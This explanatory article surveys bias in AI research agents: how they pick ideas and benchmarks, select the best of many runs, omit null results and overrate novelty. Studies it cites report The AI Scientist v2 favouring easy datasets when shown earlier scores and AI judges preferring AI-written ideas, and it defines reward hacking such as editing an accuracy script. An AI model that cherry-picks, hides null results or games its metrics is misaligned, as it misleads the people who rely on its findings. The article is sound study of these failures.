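# Bias when AI agents choose, interpret and grade their own research experiments

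## What can go wrong when an AI agent judges its own experiments?

A research agent is a language model with tools that carries out steps of research such as planning, coding, running experiments and writing. The scaffold is the software around the model that prompts it, passes it the results of its tools and repeats the cycle. An AI-scientist system is a research agent built to do the whole process, from idea to finished paper. It makes decisions that people used to make, such as which ideas to test, whether a result is real and what to include in the paper. Human scientists often favor the answer they hope for when they make such decisions, and science has developed practices such as blind review and replication to limit this bias. A newer question is whether AI agents are biased too, at which steps and how strongly.

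Machines did research before language models existed. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) traces this work back to Adam, a robot that studied yeast genes in the 2000s. Adam represented rival hypotheses in formal logic, chose experiments to distinguish between them, ran the experiments with laboratory robotics and revised the probability of each hypothesis. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) points out that Adam also logged its hypotheses in machine-readable form, so anyone could audit its claims. A language model's judgments are harder to examine, because often the only record is a sentence in a log or the fact that one run continued and another stopped.

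The AI Scientist, from the company Sakana AI and several universities, is a well-documented current system. In *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*, Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026) describe submitting three of its papers to a workshop at a machine-learning conference, where one scored above the average acceptance threshold. People had first picked out the most promising outputs at each stage. Other 2026 systems go further. Google's ScientistTwo tries to beat the method in a published machine-learning paper on the same problem. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) reports that it succeeded on 86 of 107 problems, at about $3,800 each where Google analysed the cost. Gusev and Bernal Neira themselves gave groups of ordinary coding agents only a scope, some papers and computing tools, and within weeks had more notes, drafts and proofs than they could review in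 months. They found no major scientific error in the part they had checked. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, Fujimura (2026) left even the question to the agent and reported all five runs, each of which produced a revised paper without human research input.

At OpenAI, people stay more involved in the work. *Research acceleration* (2026) reports 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every human workday in the company's research organisation. People still set the priorities and decide which results to pursue, and they stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

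### One turn of the research loop

Suppose a user asks an AI-scientist system to improve a small image classifier and write a paper on the work. The classifier sorts photographs into ten kinds of household object and gets 80% of them right. The user supplies the photographs and the training code.

The agent begins by proposing ideas, such as training for longer, or blurring the training photographs a little so that the classifier learns shapes and relies less on surface texture. This step already requires judgment about which ideas are new and worth testing. In one version of The AI Scientist, the model scores its own ideas from 1 to 10 for interestingness, novelty and feasibility, and a literature search is used to discard those too close to published work.

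The next step is triage, or deciding which ideas, experiments or results get more time and which to set aside. Here the agent chooses blurring and the photographs to test it on. Easy photographs will make the method look better than it is.

The first blurred run scores 79.6%. The idea may be wrong, or the code may have a bug. Both are common, and an agent that looks for bugs only after disappointing results will make the idea look better than it is. The agent then tries twenty strengths of blur. In the later version of The AI Scientist, such runs form a branching tree. The language model GPT-4o guides the choice of which working run to extend, and at the end of each stage a model-based evaluator picks the most promising run as the starting point for the next.

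One strength of blur reaches 81.9%, and the agent has to interpret that result. Blurring may help, or one of the twenty tries may have been lucky. The blurred copies may also have helped only by making the training data more varied, in which case any other distortion would have worked just as well.

An AI judge is a language model that grades ideas, results or papers, sometimes using tools to check them. The last step of The AI Scientist is an AI judge that writes five reviews following a conference's guidelines, then combines them into a decision to accept or reject.

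Finally, the agent writes the report and decides whether to include the other nineteen blur strengths. Most of them had no detectable effect (a null result). If the report omits them, they appear only in the trace log, the full record of the agent's steps, tool calls, code and intermediate results.

The accuracy score settles few of these questions. *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (2026), a paper on a research loop for robot navigation, says that current systems handle execution well, but that no metric determines what to run next, which direction to abandon or which result merits a closer look.

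### Bias, and what it is not

A bias is an error that tends to go in one direction. An agent that misreads its tables at random, half the time in favour of blurring and half the time against, is unreliable but unbiased, and its mistakes will average out over more runs. More runs won't correct a bias, and they will make the wrong answer look more certain.

The best-known kind of bias is confirmation bias, which means seeking, interpreting or weighing evidence in ways that favour an existing belief. The one-sided bug hunt is an example. Post-hoc selection means choosing what to report after seeing which results look best. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) likens it to p-hacking, which means trying analyses until one gives a statistically significant result and reporting that one.

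An agent that runs only one analysis can still bias its result if it uses the data to choose that analysis. Every analysis rests on a specification, which is one complete set of choices about the outcome, the sample, the control variables and the statistical model. For the classifier, the outcome could be accuracy over all photographs or the average of the accuracies for the ten kinds of object. The sample could include or exclude damaged photographs, and the comparison could hold training time equal or not. One dataset allows many defensible specifications, which statisticians call forking paths, and these can lead to different conclusions. The standard guard against this bias is preregistration, which means fixing the hypotheses and analysis in writing before anyone knows the results.

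Prior knowledge can also bias an agent's conclusions. An answer is evidence-grounded if it changes as it should when the supplied data change. An agent that has read many papers praising blurring might conclude that blurring helps, regardless of what the results table shows. Its answer would then be ungrounded even when it is right.

Bias differs from fabrication, which means inventing results, because every number in a biased paper can be genuine. It also differs from reward hacking, which means raising a score in a way that defeats its purpose, for instance by training on the test photographs or editing the script that computes accuracy. Bias and reward hacking are sometimes hard to tell apart. An agent that keeps the run with the highest test accuracy out of twenty hasn't tampered with anything, but the accuracy it reports no longer reliably measures how well the classifier will do on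 new photographs.

All of these biases can arise without intent. For example, a scaffold that keeps only the highest score will inflate results whichever model it runs.

### How to test for a bias

Readers can rarely detect an agent's bias from a finished paper, because they cannot see what the agent would have concluded under different conditions. Experimenters therefore test for bias by changing one feature of the agent's situation, holding the rest fixed, running the agent many times under each condition and comparing its decisions.

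An agent's judgment of evidence can depend on something that should not matter, such as who proposed the idea being tested. Suppose an agent sees the same table of blurring results with one of two notes, saying either that blurring was its own idea or that a colleague suggested it. If it calls the evidence convincing in 70 of 100 runs with the first note and 50 of 100 with the second, the gap of 20 percentage points measures the effect of ownership. One answer per note would prove little, because language models answer the same prompt differently from run to run. With 100 runs per note, the standard error of the gap is about 7 points, so a gap of 20 is unlikely to be due to chance.

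In other tests the feature should affect the agent's decision, so an unchanged decision is a bad sign. For example, if the two columns of the table are swapped so that blurring now lowers accuracy, the agent should reverse its conclusion.

Testing an agent for bias is difficult because the test should change only one thing at a time. An agent that seems to prefer an easy dataset may prefer it because it is famous, and a good score on a public dataset may come from memory. To avoid both problems, Luo and colleagues tested two open-source systems, The AI Scientist v2 and Agent Laboratory, on an invented task in which a hidden rule accepts or rejects sequences of coloured shapes. When they studied the choice of datasets, they gave each dataset a random five-letter name and shuffled the order in every run. This makes the comparison cleaner but less realistic, since sorting coloured shapes is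 very different from the research that people want agents to do.

Measurements of bias can also become outdated. Gusev and Bernal Neira argue that a limitation measured on one model is evidence about that model on that date, and that the system around the model can change the outcome too. The same caution applies to a measured bias. Better models will not necessarily lose their biases, because some of the distortion comes from the procedure and would occur with any model.

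### The arithmetic of picking the best

If blurring has no effect in the earlier example of twenty blur strengths, every variant has a true accuracy of 80%, the same as the baseline. Training starts from random numbers, however, so the measured accuracy varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 1 point. The average of the twenty scores will be close to 80%. But the highest of twenty draws from a bell curve is, on average, about 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the best variant will score about 81.9% on average, and the agent could report an improvement that doesn't exist. If it runs that variant again from a new random start, the expected advantage over the baseline is zero, because the luck that produced the highest score does not carry over.

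Statisticians call this the winner's curse. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) analyzes the more realistic case in which some variants really are better than others. Suppose there are n variants, their true effects have standard deviation s, and the noise has standard deviation e. Let κ be the expected maximum of n standard normal draws. The winner's measured lead over the average variant is then κ√(s² + e²) on average, and s²/(s² + e²) of that lead is real. With twenty variants and s = e = 1, the winner appears to lead by 2.6 points but truly leads by 1.3. With s = 0, as in the example, the whole lead is noise.

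Significance tests have the same problem. When there is no effect, a test at the 5% level still gives a false positive one time in twenty. If an agent runs twenty independent tests of this kind, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%.

| Variants tried, none truly better | Expected lead of the best, in units of noise | Chance of at least one false positive at the 5% level |
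|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5% |
| 4 | 1.03 | 19% |
| 16 | 1.77 | 56% |
| 20 | 1.87 | 64% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 99% |

Variants that share test photographs and a baseline are not fully independent, which pulls the last column down somewhat.

Hu and Tang also measured the effect in practice. They had a small language model, Qwen3.5-4B, rewrite its own instructions for two text-sorting tasks and keep each rewrite that scored better on a fixed set of test items. With a starting instruction that already worked well and only 16 test items, the reported gains were 12.5 and 14.1 points, but accuracy on 600 items not used for selection changed by −2.2 and 0.0 points. With 256 test items, the reported gains were 5.4 and 3.3 points, and the actual gains were 4.3 and 1.8. These are averages over four runs, so the decimals mean little, but the gap between reported and actual gains was clearly larger with the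 smaller test set.

Their model allows a worse outcome, in which a keep-if-better loop steadily lowers performance even though every accepted change shows a gain. This happens if every proposed change does the same slight harm and each round draws fresh test items. This is a theoretical result. Their early runs, which reused the same items, did show a loss, but it did not recur in the preregistered runs.

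### What automation changes

People sometimes mistake lucky results for real improvements, and an AI agent can do so far more often because it can run many more experiments. Fortune (2026) reported that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy left an agent to improve the training of a small language model for two days, and it ran 700 experiments and found 20 improvements. If none of 700 changes had any effect, about 35 would still pass a test with a 5% false-positive rate. Karpathy's 20 improvements probably weren't just luck, because applying them together to a larger model sped up its training by 11%. Agents can also produce many whole papers. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a survey of the field, puts the price as low as $15 per paper, so a user can have twenty written and submit only the best one.

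Automation also gives one model several roles. In the later version of The AI Scientist, OpenAI's o3 both proposes the ideas and criticises the code that tests them, though other models write the code, inspect the plots and handle the review. The critic misses problems that fall in a blind spot it shares with the proposer. Outside checks on the research loop are rare. Of nine systems that Ding and colleagues classed as feeding results back into the next step, seven relied on an internal signal such as a benchmark score or an automated review. Only one, a materials-science platform older than today's language models, relied on an independent measurement. Fujimura's system partly addresses the problem by having a reviewer from another model family rerun the study from its records.

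Finally, readers usually get little beyond the paper itself. Ding and colleagues examined 24 systems and found that 83% released their code, but only 38% released the random seeds or execution traces that would let someone reproduce a run. About two thirds disclosed how they had selected their results, but this figure is rough because a second coder, working from abstracts, agreed with the first on that item only 60% of the time. In the classifier example, one short line could state how many strengths of blur the agent tried. Without that line, a reader can't tell whether a reported 81.9% came from trying one strength or twenty. If blurring does nothing, the lead expected from chance is zero with one strength and 1.9 points with twenty.

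## How do agents decide which ideas and benchmarks to test?

A research agent rules out most of its options before it runs any experiment. In the classifier example, it chose blurring over longer training, then chose the photographs to test blurring on. Errors at this stage are hard to spot because the agent never tests the ideas it drops, so nobody learns whether they would have worked.

### A tournament of ideas

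Some systems have a model score each idea separately, as The AI Scientist does. Others have it compare ideas two at a time. Google's Co-Scientist, a group of agents built on the language model Gemini, uses comparisons to rank scientific hypotheses, mostly in biomedicine. Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, describe the process:

1. A scientist writes a research goal, such as finding existing drugs that might treat a type of leukaemia. The system turns the goal into criteria for judging hypotheses, such as plausibility, novelty and testability.
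2. A Generation agent searches the literature, simulates debates between experts and writes hypotheses.
3. A Reflection agent reviews them. A quick review without web search discards the obviously flawed ones, and a fuller review checks the rest against published papers.
4. Each new hypothesis enters a tournament with a rating of 1200. A Ranking agent matches it against others, preferably similar ones, and gives priority to hypotheses that are new or highly rated. For the top hypotheses, the model simulates a debate of several turns before picking a winner. For the others it decides in a single turn.
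5. An Evolution agent writes new hypotheses by combining, simplifying or extending the leaders. The originals stay in the tournament, and the new versions have to win matches of their own.
6. A Meta-review agent summarises the patterns in the reviews and debates, and the system adds this summary to the other agents' prompts for the next round.

At the end, the scientist receives a ranked list and decides what to test in the laboratory.

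This design gives one model's preferences a lot of influence, because Gemini writes the hypotheses, picks the winners and gives the agents that write hypotheses feedback on what tends to win. Averaged over 203 research goals, the ratings of the best hypotheses rose as the system kept working. The hypotheses may have improved, or they may have come to fit Gemini's preferences more closely. The ratings can't show which, because, as Gottweis and colleagues note, they are not based on independent ground truth. The system in *Bayes-Entropy Collaborative Driven Agents for Research Hypotheses Generation and Optimization* (2025) has the same problem, since it tracks its progress by having a language model compare its hypotheses with the abstracts of real papers.

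Gottweis and colleagues checked the ratings against known answers by running Co-Scientist on GPQA, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions. Higher-rated answers were more often correct, and the top-rated answer was correct for 78.4% of questions. The tournament ratings therefore indicate correctness to some extent, at least on questions that already have an answer.

The evidence on open questions is weaker. Experts ranked the outputs of Co-Scientist and three other models on 11 research goals. Co-Scientist came first with an average rank of 2.36, but a random ordering of four outputs would give each an average of 2.5. In the leukaemia project, oncologists picked five drugs from the 30 top-ranked candidates, and three inhibited cancer cells in the laboratory. That is encouraging, but without a test of low-ranked drugs it is hard to say how much of the success came from the ranking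 rather than the oncologists.

### How a slight preference becomes a lasting gap

Co-Scientist's ratings use the Elo system, which comes from chess. If two hypotheses i and j have ratings R_i and R_j, the expected score of i in a match between them is

E_i = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_j − R_i)/400)).

After the match, the rating of i becomes R_i + K(S_i − E_i), where S_i is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. The constant K determines how much a match can change a rating. *SciNav* (2026), which describes a coding agent that ranks its own solutions this way, sets K to 32. With that value, if two hypotheses start at 1200, the winner of their first match rises to 1216 and the loser falls to 1184.

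Now suppose that two hypotheses are equally good, but one has a longer description, and the judge picks the longer one 60% of the time. Their ratings will drift apart until the longer one's expected score is also 0.6. Solving the formula for the gap gives 400 × log10(0.6/0.4), or about 70 points. At that gap, a win adds 12.8 points to the longer hypothesis's rating and a loss subtracts 19.2. Since it wins 60% of its matches, the gains and losses cancel out on average, and further matches don't close the gap.

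A gap of 70 points matters because the system acts on the highest-rated hypotheses. For example, a large pool of hypotheses might be split evenly between long and short descriptions, with the two halves equally good and the ratings within each following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 70 points. If the judge's preference for length raised the long half by 70 points, about 87% of the top tenth would have long descriptions. The Evolution agent would build mostly on those, so the next round would start with even more long descriptions.

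Gottweis and colleagues tested whether the order of the hypotheses affects the judge's choice by showing it 2,000 pairs in both orders. With a simple prompt, Gemini 2.0 Flash favoured whichever hypothesis came second, and the debate prompt almost eliminated this bias. Randomising the order would also average it out, since each hypothesis would come second in about half its matches. A preference for long descriptions is harder to remove, and swapping the order doesn't reveal it because the judge would favour the longer hypothesis in either position.

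*SciArena* (2025), which uses the same formula to rank language models on scientific questions, warns that ratings updated after every match also depend on the order of the matches.

### Choosing the datasets

After choosing an idea, an agent has to decide which benchmarks to test it on. To study this choice, Luo and colleagues used their invented task with sequences of coloured shapes. Each dataset has a hidden rule that combines several conditions, such as "exactly three triangles, and the fourth symbol is red". They built 20 increasingly difficult datasets. Each has a more complex rule, more kinds of symbol or longer sequences than the one before, but all have the same number of examples.

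The systems saw only the datasets' random names and the best accuracy that earlier methods had supposedly reached on each one. Luo and colleagues had made up these scores, setting them lower for harder datasets. Each system had to pick four of the 20 datasets. They ran the test 1,000 times with the scores and 1,000 times without them.

The AI Scientist v2 often ignored the instruction to name its datasets. It named them in 350 of its 1,000 research ideas when it saw the scores and in 308 when it did not. Among those ideas, the choices fell into five levels of difficulty as follows:

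| Difficulty | With earlier scores | Without earlier scores |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 47.1% | 18.0% |
| Moderate | 16.4% | 17.9% |
| Standard | 11.5% | 22.6% |
| Hard | 9.0% | 18.2% |
| Extreme | 15.9% | 23.3% |

An even spread would put 20% in each row. Only the choices without scores are statistically compatible with that.

Agent Laboratory, by contrast, usually picked the first four datasets on the list. It did so in 82.4% of the 945 runs with scores in which it picked datasets, and in 79.6% of 927 runs without scores. A system choosing four datasets at random would pick the first four about once in 4,845 runs.

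Only the behaviour of The AI Scientist v2 looks like a bias towards success. The scores clearly caused it, since the preference for easy datasets disappeared when Luo and colleagues removed the scores. It's less clear why the scores had this effect. A high earlier score means that a new method will probably score high too, but it also leaves little room for improvement (at most 5 points if the best method already reaches 95%). An agent trying to report a large improvement would do better to pick datasets with low earlier scores. The system may have preferred high absolute numbers or taken a high score as a sign of a well-established dataset. In both cases, its experiments would provide little evidence about whether the method works on hard problems.

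Agent Laboratory simply tended to choose the first four datasets on the list. The experimenters shuffled the list in every run, so those four were no easier than the others on average. Outside the experiment, people rarely shuffle such lists. If a user puts familiar or easy datasets first, the agent will favour them, and the result will look just like cherry-picking.

Shuffling the list would make Agent Laboratory's tendency harmless but would do nothing for The AI Scientist v2. Hiding the earlier scores would help with The AI Scientist v2, but it would also remove information that a careful researcher would want. It is unclear whether the language models or the scaffolds produced these behaviours, because each system ran with its own scaffold and largely its own default models. Both systems used models from 2025 or earlier.

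### Do the ideas that look best work best?

Favouring ideas that seem likely to succeed is sensible if the forecasts are good, because experiments take time and money. *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) tested how reliable judgments of ideas are. It used 43 ideas for new ways to prompt language models, 19 written by human experts and 24 by an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the agent started from 4,000 seed ideas per topic, removed duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament of pairwise matches.

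Si and colleagues randomly assigned each idea to a researcher, who did not know its source. Each researcher spent about 100 hours on the experiments and wrote a short paper. Expert reviewers, who also did not know the source of the ideas, then scored the projects on the same ten-point scales that other experts had used for the ideas alone.

| | Before the experiments | After the experiments |
|---|---|---|
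| Effectiveness, AI ideas | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Effectiveness, human ideas | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall score, AI ideas | 5.38 | 3.41 |
| Overall score, human ideas | 4.60 | 3.97 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than those of the human ideas on every scale used in both rounds. The human ideas ended up ahead, but with only 43 projects, the final difference could be due to chance. Scores before the experiments in most cases correlated only weakly with scores afterwards.

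The reviewers' comments suggest why. When they saw only an idea, they often assumed the method would work and considered how interesting that would be. When they saw results, they checked whether it had worked and noticed missing comparisons and heavy computing requirements. The AI ideas also tended to include studies with human evaluators, which the researchers replaced with automatic scoring in six projects. This was a smaller factor, and leaving out those six projects did not change the conclusion.

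The winner's curse may also have contributed, because a tournament among thousands of ideas favours those that its judge overrates. This would raise the human reviewers' first scores only if they overrated the same kinds of ideas as the judge. Both might overrate ideas that are written confidently and in detail, for example. But the agent may have had weaker ideas, and the comparison with human ideas does not show which explanation is right. Since people gave all the scores, the study also does not measure how much an AI judge would have overrated the ideas.

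### Can a model forecast the results?

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, tested how well language models forecast experimental results. They collected pairs of competing methods from conference papers, removed the results and asked models which method had won on more benchmarks. In each of the 1,585 test pairs, at least one method was newer than the training data of the model they used, GPT-4.1.

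GPT-4.1 got about 52% of the pairs right, even with a tool for searching earlier papers, and reasoning models such as o3 did little better. After Wen and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on the outcomes of 6,000 older pairs, it got 77% right with the search tool.

The 52% understates the untrained model's ability to forecast. Wen and colleagues showed the model each pair in both orders and counted its answer as wrong if it changed with the order. A model that guessed at random each time would be right in both orders for only 25% of the pairs. The untrained models may therefore have had some ability to forecast, with their scores lowered by the same kind of order effect that Gottweis and colleagues found in their judge.

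The comparison with people is promising, though small. On 45 pairs about language models, the trained system was right on 29, while majority votes of five experts were right on 22. Wen and colleagues also tested the system on unpublished projects from the research on AI-generated ideas, pairing each new idea with the baseline it was supposed to beat, which is closer to the decision an agent faces. The system got 21 of 33 pairs right, and random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time.

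Even the trained system had biases that could cause errors. Wen and colleagues checked 289 features of ideas, such as being more mathematical or more specialised. On average, the system's accuracy was 81.3% when the winning idea had more of the feature and 68.5% when the losing idea did. It was especially biased towards complex and specialised ideas. On one measure of specialisation, its accuracy was 80.6% when the winning idea was more specialised and 62.0% when the losing idea was. Some of this bias may be justified, because complex ideas may win more often. Adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas had little effect.

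A model's forecasts also depend on what it reads. In a test on 600 pairs, GPT-4.1 scored 42.0% with no search tool, 38.8% when it read only the abstracts of related papers, and 53.0% when it read summaries of the full papers. The abstracts made it favour older ideas.

*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that small models trained on past results can match or beat frontier models at this kind of comparison. Its data come from public leaderboards and cover only language processing, and it doesn't establish how much such a model would help an agent choose what to work on. The two studies suggest that models can be trained to forecast research results, but that an agent shouldn't assume a general-purpose model can do it.

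### A literature short of null results

The training pairs in these studies come from published work, so ideas that failed and never became papers are missing. The same is true of much that an agent reads when it looks for something to test. Chauhan (2026), in *Dead Science Walking*, argues that this makes AI-scientist systems expect too much success, and defines a measure of the problem called the null result gap:

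Δ = P(the literature presents h as successful) − P(h is true or replicates),

where h is a hypothesis drawn from the published literature. If papers in a field present 92% of their hypotheses as successful, but only 36% hold up when other scientists repeat the studies, the gap is 0.92 − 0.36 = 0.56.

The 36% in Chauhan's estimate for psychology comes from a project that repeated 100 studies, and the 92% is an assumption. The estimate for drug discovery is 0.60, based partly on a project that tried to reproduce 53 landmark studies and succeeded with 11. The estimate for cancer biology is 0.35. Chauhan describes all three as order-of-magnitude estimates for fields with unusually well-documented replication problems. The true gaps could be smaller, because a failed replication doesn't prove that a hypothesis is false.

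Chauhan illustrates the danger with ego depletion, the theory that self-control draws on a limited supply that runs down with use. Many early papers supported it, but a large preregistered replication across several laboratories found little evidence for it. If an agent searched for ways to improve self-control and found only the early papers, it could propose a new treatment based on ego depletion. An AI judge could then reward the proposal for its relevance and its many citations, all of which would be real.

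Chauhan also argues that each stage of an AI-scientist system can make the distortion worse. A search for a hypothesis tends to return papers that support it, the model turns mixed evidence into a confident summary, and the judge scores confident claims higher. Chauhan assigns these stages multipliers of 1.4, 1.3 and 1.2, for a combined amplification of 2.18. The multipliers are loosely based on research about publication bias, summaries and AI judges, and nobody has measured them in an AI-scientist system. Multiplying the gap for psychology by 2.18 gives 1.22, but two probabilities can't differ by more than 1. Chauhan therefore calls the result an index, which means it can't be used to estimate how far off an agent's expectations would be.

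The larger weakness is that Chauhan argues from what agents read without testing how they use it. Gottweis and colleagues acknowledge that Co-Scientist lacks access to many negative results, which could bias it. But language models' training data also covers failed replications and publication bias, so they may already discount what papers claim. The closest behavioural evidence Chauhan cites is a study in which GPT-4o mini wrote 6,510 quality reports on 217 papers with serious known problems, mostly retractions, and never mentioned those problems. This suggests that models can miss warnings about published work, but it doesn't measure how much success they expect from a new experiment.

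A direct test would give agents the same literature with and without the null results, ask them to forecast a set of experiments, and compare the forecasts with the actual results. It should also record which experiments the agents choose, because excessive optimism may not affect that choice. If missing null results made an agent overrate every idea equally, its ranking of ideas would stay the same, and it would only run too many experiments or give up on them too late. The ranking changes when a larger share of null results is missing in some areas than in others. Chauhan's rough estimates, which range from 0.35 to 0.60, suggest that such differences exist, in which case an agent choosing between areas would favor those with the largest share missing.

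## Do AI systems overrate the novelty of research ideas?

A research agent often has to decide whether an idea is new. If it gets this wrong, it may spend its experiments on a known result and then report that result as a discovery. The claim that AI systems overrate novelty can mean three different things, and each needs its own test:

- Models overrate research ideas in general. The test is to compare their scores with experts' scores.
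- Models overrate ideas written by AI. The test is whether they overrate those ideas more than human ones.
- A system overrates its own ideas. The test is whether it favours them over equally novel ideas from other AI systems.

Researchers have directly tested how models judge ideas, including AI-written ones, and the results are mixed. The evidence on how a system judges its own ideas is indirect.

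### How systems score novelty

The simplest way to assess an idea's novelty is to ask a model for a rating, which depends on what the model retained of the literature from training. Other systems search the literature first. In the first version of The AI Scientist, the model sends queries to Semantic Scholar, a search engine for papers, and receives up to ten results per query. After at most ten rounds, it labels the idea novel or not. Novelty can also be assessed without a model's verdict, using a similarity measure. A program converts the idea and each paper into a list of numbers, called a vector, and calculates how similar the vectors are, with 1 meaning that they point in the same direction.

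Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *LigBench*, combine these methods into one score from 0 to 5:

1. A language model gives the idea a novelty rating L.
2. A program retrieves related papers and computes each one's similarity to the idea. It combines the highest similarity and the average into w = 0.6 × highest + 0.4 × average.
3. It converts w into a novelty score, S = 5 × (1 − 1/(1 + e^(−12(w − 0.72)))), which falls as similarity rises.
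4. The final score is 0.7 × S + 0.3 × L.

Suppose the model rates the idea of blurring training photographs at 4, and the search finds five papers with similarities of 0.85, 0.75, 0.70, 0.65 and 0.60. Then w is 0.794, S is about 1.46 and the final score is 2.2. If the search misses the closest paper, w falls to 0.72, S rises to 2.5 and the final score becomes 2.95. That increase is larger than the gap between accepted and rejected papers in a sample of 50 submissions to the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, where accepted papers averaged 2.63 and rejected ones 2.23.

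The combined score had a correlation of 0.72 with human judgments of novelty, compared with 0.65 for the model's rating alone and 0.70 for similarity alone. Wang and colleagues chose the weights that gave the best correlation, so the combined score's small advantage may be partly luck.

### Old techniques labelled as new

In *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) ran the first version of The AI Scientist with GPT-4o on recommender systems, the software that suggests films or products. They supplied two example ideas of their own, and the system produced ten more. It labelled all twelve as novel, although several were established techniques, such as micro-batching, which updates a model after each small group of examples. The system had rejected some ideas in earlier trials, so the label was not automatic. Beel and colleagues blame the system's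 search, which matched keywords without comparing the underlying ideas.

In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) had experts look for the sources of AI-written research documents. The experts found significant plagiarism, which automated detectors did not reliably catch. Some of the copied ideas had also passed expert review, so human approval doesn't guarantee that an idea is new.

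Newer models have not made this kind of check reliable. *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues, 2026) tested the novelty check from The AI Scientist v2 on 299 abstracts of papers submitted to ICLR, another machine-learning conference. The researchers chose papers from the extremes: 154 were highly rated and reviewers had praised their originality, while 145 were poorly rated and reviewers had disputed their originality.

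The published accuracy scores imply that, with Claude Opus 4.6, the check labelled 223 of the 299 ideas as novel, including 83 of the 145 disputed ones. With GPT-5.4, it labelled only 37 as novel and missed 126 of the 154 praised ones. The check therefore overrated novelty with Claude Opus 4.6 and underrated it with GPT-5.4.

### A pull towards the middle

RINoBench, a benchmark that Schopf and Färber (2026), in *Is this Idea Novel?*, introduced, tests novelty judgments across the whole range. They started with 6,410 papers submitted to ICLR in 2022 and 2023, whose reviewers had scored technical and empirical novelty. They kept papers on which those scores differed by at most one point, averaged the scores and converted them to a five-point scale. A language model then condensed each paper into a problem, an objective and an approach. After quality checks, 1,381 ideas remained, each with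 the titles and abstracts of about 25 related papers on average. The 277 ideas in the test set have these scores:

| Score | Meaning | Test ideas |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Not novel: everything exists in earlier work | 15 |
| 2 | Marginally novel: a minor variation | 60 |
| 3 | Somewhat novel: a new combination, new context or small improvement | 87 |
| 4 | Novel: some aspects are new | 81 |
| 5 | Highly novel: may open new directions | 34 |

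None of the seven models tested, including GPT-5 and o3, gave the correct score of 1. They mostly gave 3s and 4s. Yet their explanations contained most of the reviewers' arguments, including those about what earlier work had already done.

Five of the seven models also never correctly gave a 5, so the absence of "not novel" ratings does not by itself show that models overrate ideas overall. A model that sticks to the middle of the scale overrates weak ideas and underrates strong ones, and whether it overrates the average idea depends on where its ratings cluster. The reviewers' average rating on the test set was 3.2, so a model that gave every idea a 4 would overrate the average idea by 0.8 points. Llama 3.3 70B did almost exactly as well as such a model. Even the best models were off by 0.93 points on average, while a model that gave every idea a 3 would have been off by only 0.86.

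Schopf, Schreieder and Aizawa (2026), in *Think-Probe-Respond*, ran the same test on six other models, most of them newer, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4. They describe the problem as a bias towards "medium novelty". The models again mostly gave 3s and 4s, and only Gemini 3 Pro occasionally gave 1s and 5s. The two studies agree, but they use the same test ideas and have the same first author, so the second does not independently confirm the first.

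Newer models may give lower scores than older ones, closer to the reviewers' average. All seven models in the earlier study did best on ideas that reviewers had scored 4, while five of the six in the later study did best on ideas scored 3. If newer models do score lower, they still overrate the weakest ideas but may no longer overrate ideas in general.

Schopf and colleagues argue that models recognise novelty better than they score it. Their method lets a model reason about an idea, then feeds its internal activations at the end of that reasoning to a simple classifier trained on reviewers' scores. The model then receives the classifier's score and writes an explanation to match. On a measure of accuracy that weights all five scores equally, this method beat the best alternative by 22% on average, but its results were still only 20 to 25 out of 100. For four of the nine models, the classifier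 did about as well or better with activations from the start of the reasoning, so the reasoning may add little. Some of the gain may also come from the classifier learning what reviewers tend to reward.

### Ideas written by AI

The clearest evidence that models overrate AI-written work concerns research questions, which come before any method. Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, gave models the background papers behind a published computer science paper and asked each model for five questions. They compared the best of the five with the question that the published paper had pursued. On 50 such comparisons, two experts and two AI judges decided which question was less obvious, and the experts did not know which was which:

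| Judge | Preferred GPT-5.5's question | Preferred the published paper's question | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 14% | 78% | 8% |
| Expert 2 | 38% | 56% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82% | 8% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 52% | 18% | 30% |

The experts said many of GPT-5.5's questions sounded like gaps in the literature but were narrow and tied too closely to the background papers. A similarity measure would not have detected this, because the published questions were slightly more similar to those papers than GPT-5.5's were.

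The gap between experts and AI judges is large, but the experts agreed with each other on only 60% of the comparisons. The winner's curse may have widened the gap if the AI judges' own scores were used to pick the best of the five questions. Differences in writing style between people and models are a less likely explanation, because Gemini had reconstructed the wording of the published questions.

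Sternlicht and colleagues tested complete ideas. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write an abstract for a new idea, telling it only the research area, and paired each result with one of the 154 praised ICLR ideas. Six judges had to say which idea in each pair was more novel. For comparison, they also judged pairs in which the weaker idea came from a disputed ICLR paper. Their accuracy, counting a tie as half right, was:

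| Judge | Weaker idea human-written | Weaker idea AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.2% | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 81.5% | 72.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82.8% | 88.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 87.0% | 66.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 85.4% | 77.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 85.4% | 80.5% |

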